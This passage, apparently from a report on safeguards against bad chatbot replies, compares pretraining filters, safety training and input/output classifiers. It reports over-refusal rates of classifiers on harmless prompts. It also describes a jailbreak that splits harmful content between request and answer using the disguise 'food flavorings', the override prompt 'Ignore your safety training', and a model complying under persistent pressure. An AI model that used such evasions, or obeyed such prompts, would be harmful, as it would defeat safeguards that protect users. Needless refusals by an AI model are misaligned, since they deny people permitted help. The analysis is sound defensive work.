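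Some indirect evidence comes from training the main chatbot on polite conversations, which cut flagged replies to ordinary Reddit threads from 19.3% to 10.0%. In conversations where people tried to provoke it, 57.2% of replies were acceptable before this training and 55.0% after, so the cleaner examples didn't prepare it for provocation. Later experiments with refusals and rewritten text support the same conclusion.

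The paid testers also had more success later in a chat. The odds of an unacceptable reply rose by about 15% with each message, or about fourfold over ten messages. Xu and colleagues think the testers were learning each chatbot's weak spots, but persona drift would produce the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could insert the same provoking message early in some chats and late in others, without letting the tester choose it.

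### What developers do now

Leading developers filter their pretraining data and then add other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025), the company used its Moderation API, which scores text for harmful content, and other classifiers to keep harmful or sensitive material such as sexual content involving minors out of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (2026) describes similar filtering. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic material, violent material, and content that violates child sexual abuse laws among what it filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) mentions only "deduplication and classification".

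None of these descriptions mentions flattery, agreement or unwelcome affection, and they are too short to show how strict the filters are. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies reveal little about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly out of concern about copyright.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The model scored 30.8% on multiple-choice questions related to such weapons, compared with 33.7% without filtering and 25% for guessing. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests.

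The researchers also added a second filtering step that used a much larger model. That model had been the most accurate on test documents, but the two-step filter did not lower the weapons score at all. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which a language model had written. A classifier's test score is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will work as a filter.

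Cohere, which releases its models' weights, used simple rules to filter web text for safety and quality when building *Command A* (2025). It then trained six specialist models, including one for safety, and merged them. The safety specialist learned partly from pairs of better and worse answers.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains how Reflection, Beam's developer, trained the safety model that it merged into the final system. A model receives Reflection's safety policy with a request and writes several answers with its reasoning. A judge discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and another model rewrites the rest so they don't recite the policy. Beam's safety model trains on these answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the underlying principles.

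Some training conversations already contain a bad reply from the assistant. Reflection trains the model only on the final, corrected reply, so the model practices recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong. It could not learn this from training data without such conversations.

After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the safety model refused or redirected 8.3% more harmful requests, in relative terms, but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Merging this model with Reflection's general model partly reversed both changes. On Reflection's own test of sensitive subjects, the final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It refused only 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, so the unnecessary refusals seem to be concentrated in sensitive subjects.

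Beam did best on harmful requests for adult sexual content, refusing or redirecting 96.0% of them. Its pretraining filter targeted this kind of material, but so did the later safety training. Reflection did not report results for a version without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

Beam did much worse under sustained pressure. In simulated office tasks, it never took an unsafe action when researchers placed it at a fixed decision point. When a simulated malicious user kept pressing it over many turns, it complied 14.5% of the time. The scenarios differed, so persistence may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who ran only the fixed test would have seen no unsafe actions.

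### What a check on inputs and outputs costs

In 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that check conversations for help with making weapons. People write rules about what is allowed, a language model generates examples from the rules, and the classifiers learn from the examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that the rise in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations, could be due to chance.

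Attackers learned to split harmful content between a request and its answer. For example, they told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". One classifier checked only the request and another checked only the answer, so an answer about flavorings looked harmless. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the request and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but required 50% more computation. A check for unwanted agreement would also need to cover both the request and the answer.

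Anthropic's newer system starts with a probe that reads internal numbers the model has to compute anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, the system runs a fuller check that combines the probe with a separate classifier. A flag only triggers this check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that it needs a fortieth of the extra computation used by the classifier that reads both sides of every exchange. Anthropic's testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

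A two-step system, in which a simple classifier passes uncertain cases to a better one, works only if the simple classifier has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a simple classifier nearly matched one based on a language model, at about a fifth of the cost, when the test data resembled its training data. All the simple classifiers did badly on unfamiliar data. Some rated harmful requests as safe with high confidence, so a two-step system would not have passed those requests to the better classifier.

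General-purpose language models used as classifiers can also block many harmless requests. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested two of them on 100 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A Claude Sonnet model wrongly flagged 16% of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini flagged 45%. The rates would probably be lower in everyday use, where fewer harmless requests sound dangerous.

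How well a classifier appears to work can depend heavily on which harmless prompts it is tested with. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared several public classifiers, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts by mistake. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. Another classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in both cases. The paper also reports that a separate classifier took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check, while a probe that shared the chatbot's computation took about 4 milliseconds.

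Checking replies may be harder than checking requests. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a system of checks for small language models correctly handled 81% of harmful or adversarial requests but only 70% of the cases that tested whether an output was safe. The researchers explain that the output cases often required a value judgment, such as whether a comparison between ethnic groups was acceptable. Recognizing flattery or agreement with a bigoted remark also requires such judgments, so the results for weapons probably overstate how well a check would work on these behaviors.

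A major advantage of a separate check is that developers can correct it quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's report that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but the switches affected some people with ordinary health questions. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, leaving the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the switches for biology by about 85%. If a pretraining filter had deleted too much biology, Anthropic would have had to train the model on the missing text.

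### Two layers with the same blind spot

Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 bad replies in every million, and filtering its training data cuts this to 8,000. If a check on the output then catches 90% of those, 800 remain, which is one twenty-fifth of the original number.

This calculation assumes that the check is as good at catching the remaining bad replies as it was at catching the original ones. That may be wrong if the developer uses the same classifier to filter the training data and to check replies. Suppose the classifier can recognize 18,000 of the original 20,000 bad replies, such as open insults, but not the other 2,000, such as sly agreement. When it filters the training data, it removes text that resembles the insults and leaves the sly agreement. The 12,000 bad replies that filtering prevents are then all ones the classifier can recognize, and the remaining 8,000 still include all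 2,000 that it can't.

| Bad replies per million | Different classifiers | Same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After filtering | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Caught by the output check | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Sent to users | 800 | 2,000 |

When the same classifier filters the training data and checks the output, users receive two and a half times as many bad replies. The output check alone would also have let 2,000 through, so the training-data filter adds nothing in this extreme case. If the same classifier also grades the result, it will find no bad replies. Xu and colleagues therefore refused to grade their systems this way and used human judges.

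Real layers probably fall between the two columns, because filtering out insults may also reduce some of the sly agreement. Welbl and colleagues found that strict filtering and a different classifier at the output worked better together than either did alone. Anthropic also found that its probe and its separate classifier each catch things the other misses. But Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered pretraining data with the same kind of classifier that Anthropic uses to check conversations. A developer who uses similar classifiers at both stages could measure the overlap by having people label a sample of bad replies from the filtered model and counting how many the output check catches.

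A check that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies would block about 9,900 of them for every million replies, while stopping 7,200 bad ones. At the 0.05% rate Anthropic reports for harmless requests, it would wrongly block about 500.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An output check can stop a bad reply regardless of its cause, as long as the classifier recognizes the reply as bad. But the system still has to send something in its place. Suggesting a new topic is tolerable after an insult, but it is a terrible response to a user who has just described a trauma. To improve the chatbot's own replies, a developer has to find out why they were bad.

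| Cause | Where to address it | Test that would reveal it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic training text | Filtering before pretraining | Train matching models with and without the toxic text | Loses harmless text, especially about some groups |
| Missing examples of good responses | Refusals and explanations in pretraining or post-training | Add the examples and compare replies to hostile messages | More refusals of harmless requests |
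| Likelihood objective | A different training penalty, or a correction when ranking replies | Keep the data and change only the penalty or ranking | Less fluent or less accurate text |
| Decoding | Temperature, cutoffs or a check for refusals | Give one model the same prompts at several settings | Less varied replies |
| Conversation | Reminders, limits on length, or methods that stabilize the persona | Ask the same question in a new chat and late in a long one | Interruptions and lost context |
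| Rewards | Different raters, or a corrected reward | Retrain with one reward removed | Replies that some users like less |
| Harmless-looking data | Selecting data by its predicted effect, or replacing it | Retrain without the suspected examples | Loses useful examples, including refusals |

The tests for decoding and conversation require no training, so it makes sense to run them first. The decoding test should include several tries per prompt. Howard and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 2 for each request that a model had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, and a test with one try per request would have missed most of them.

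The other tests involve training a second model, which is expensive for a large chatbot. Developers can run them on small models, as most of the researchers did, but the results may not hold for large ones.

A single reply can have several causes. If a companion chatbot flirts only late in long chats, and started doing so only after an update that rewarded thumbs-up ratings, either limiting chat length or removing the reward might stop it. Removing the reward would be better, because a length limit would also cut off harmless long chats.

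### Models that anyone can download

A separate check protects users only if someone runs it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues pointed out that a classifier makes an open model harder to share, because users have to load two models, and that anyone can leave the classifier out.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much can depend on such checks. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, but Fable 5 adds safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone who could download the weights would get them without these outside safeguards.

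Developers of open models therefore have to build more of the protection into the weights. OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open model, quoted in Fortune, describes filtering harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The evidence for filtering is strongest for this kind of knowledge, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long retraining on the filtered subject.

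There is no comparable evidence for manners. Someone who wants a rude chatbot can train an open model on insults, and filtering the original data is unlikely to stop them. The original developer can still influence how the model treats people who use it as released. Many of them run compressed versions that need less memory, but compression made little difference for Beam. Two compressed versions refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full model.

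In Reflection's tests, system prompts such as "Ignore your safety training" weakened Beam's refusals more than access to web search did. A company that builds a product on an open model writes its own system prompt and may train the model further on its own data. This training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so the company needs to repeat the safety tests on its finished product and add its own output check.
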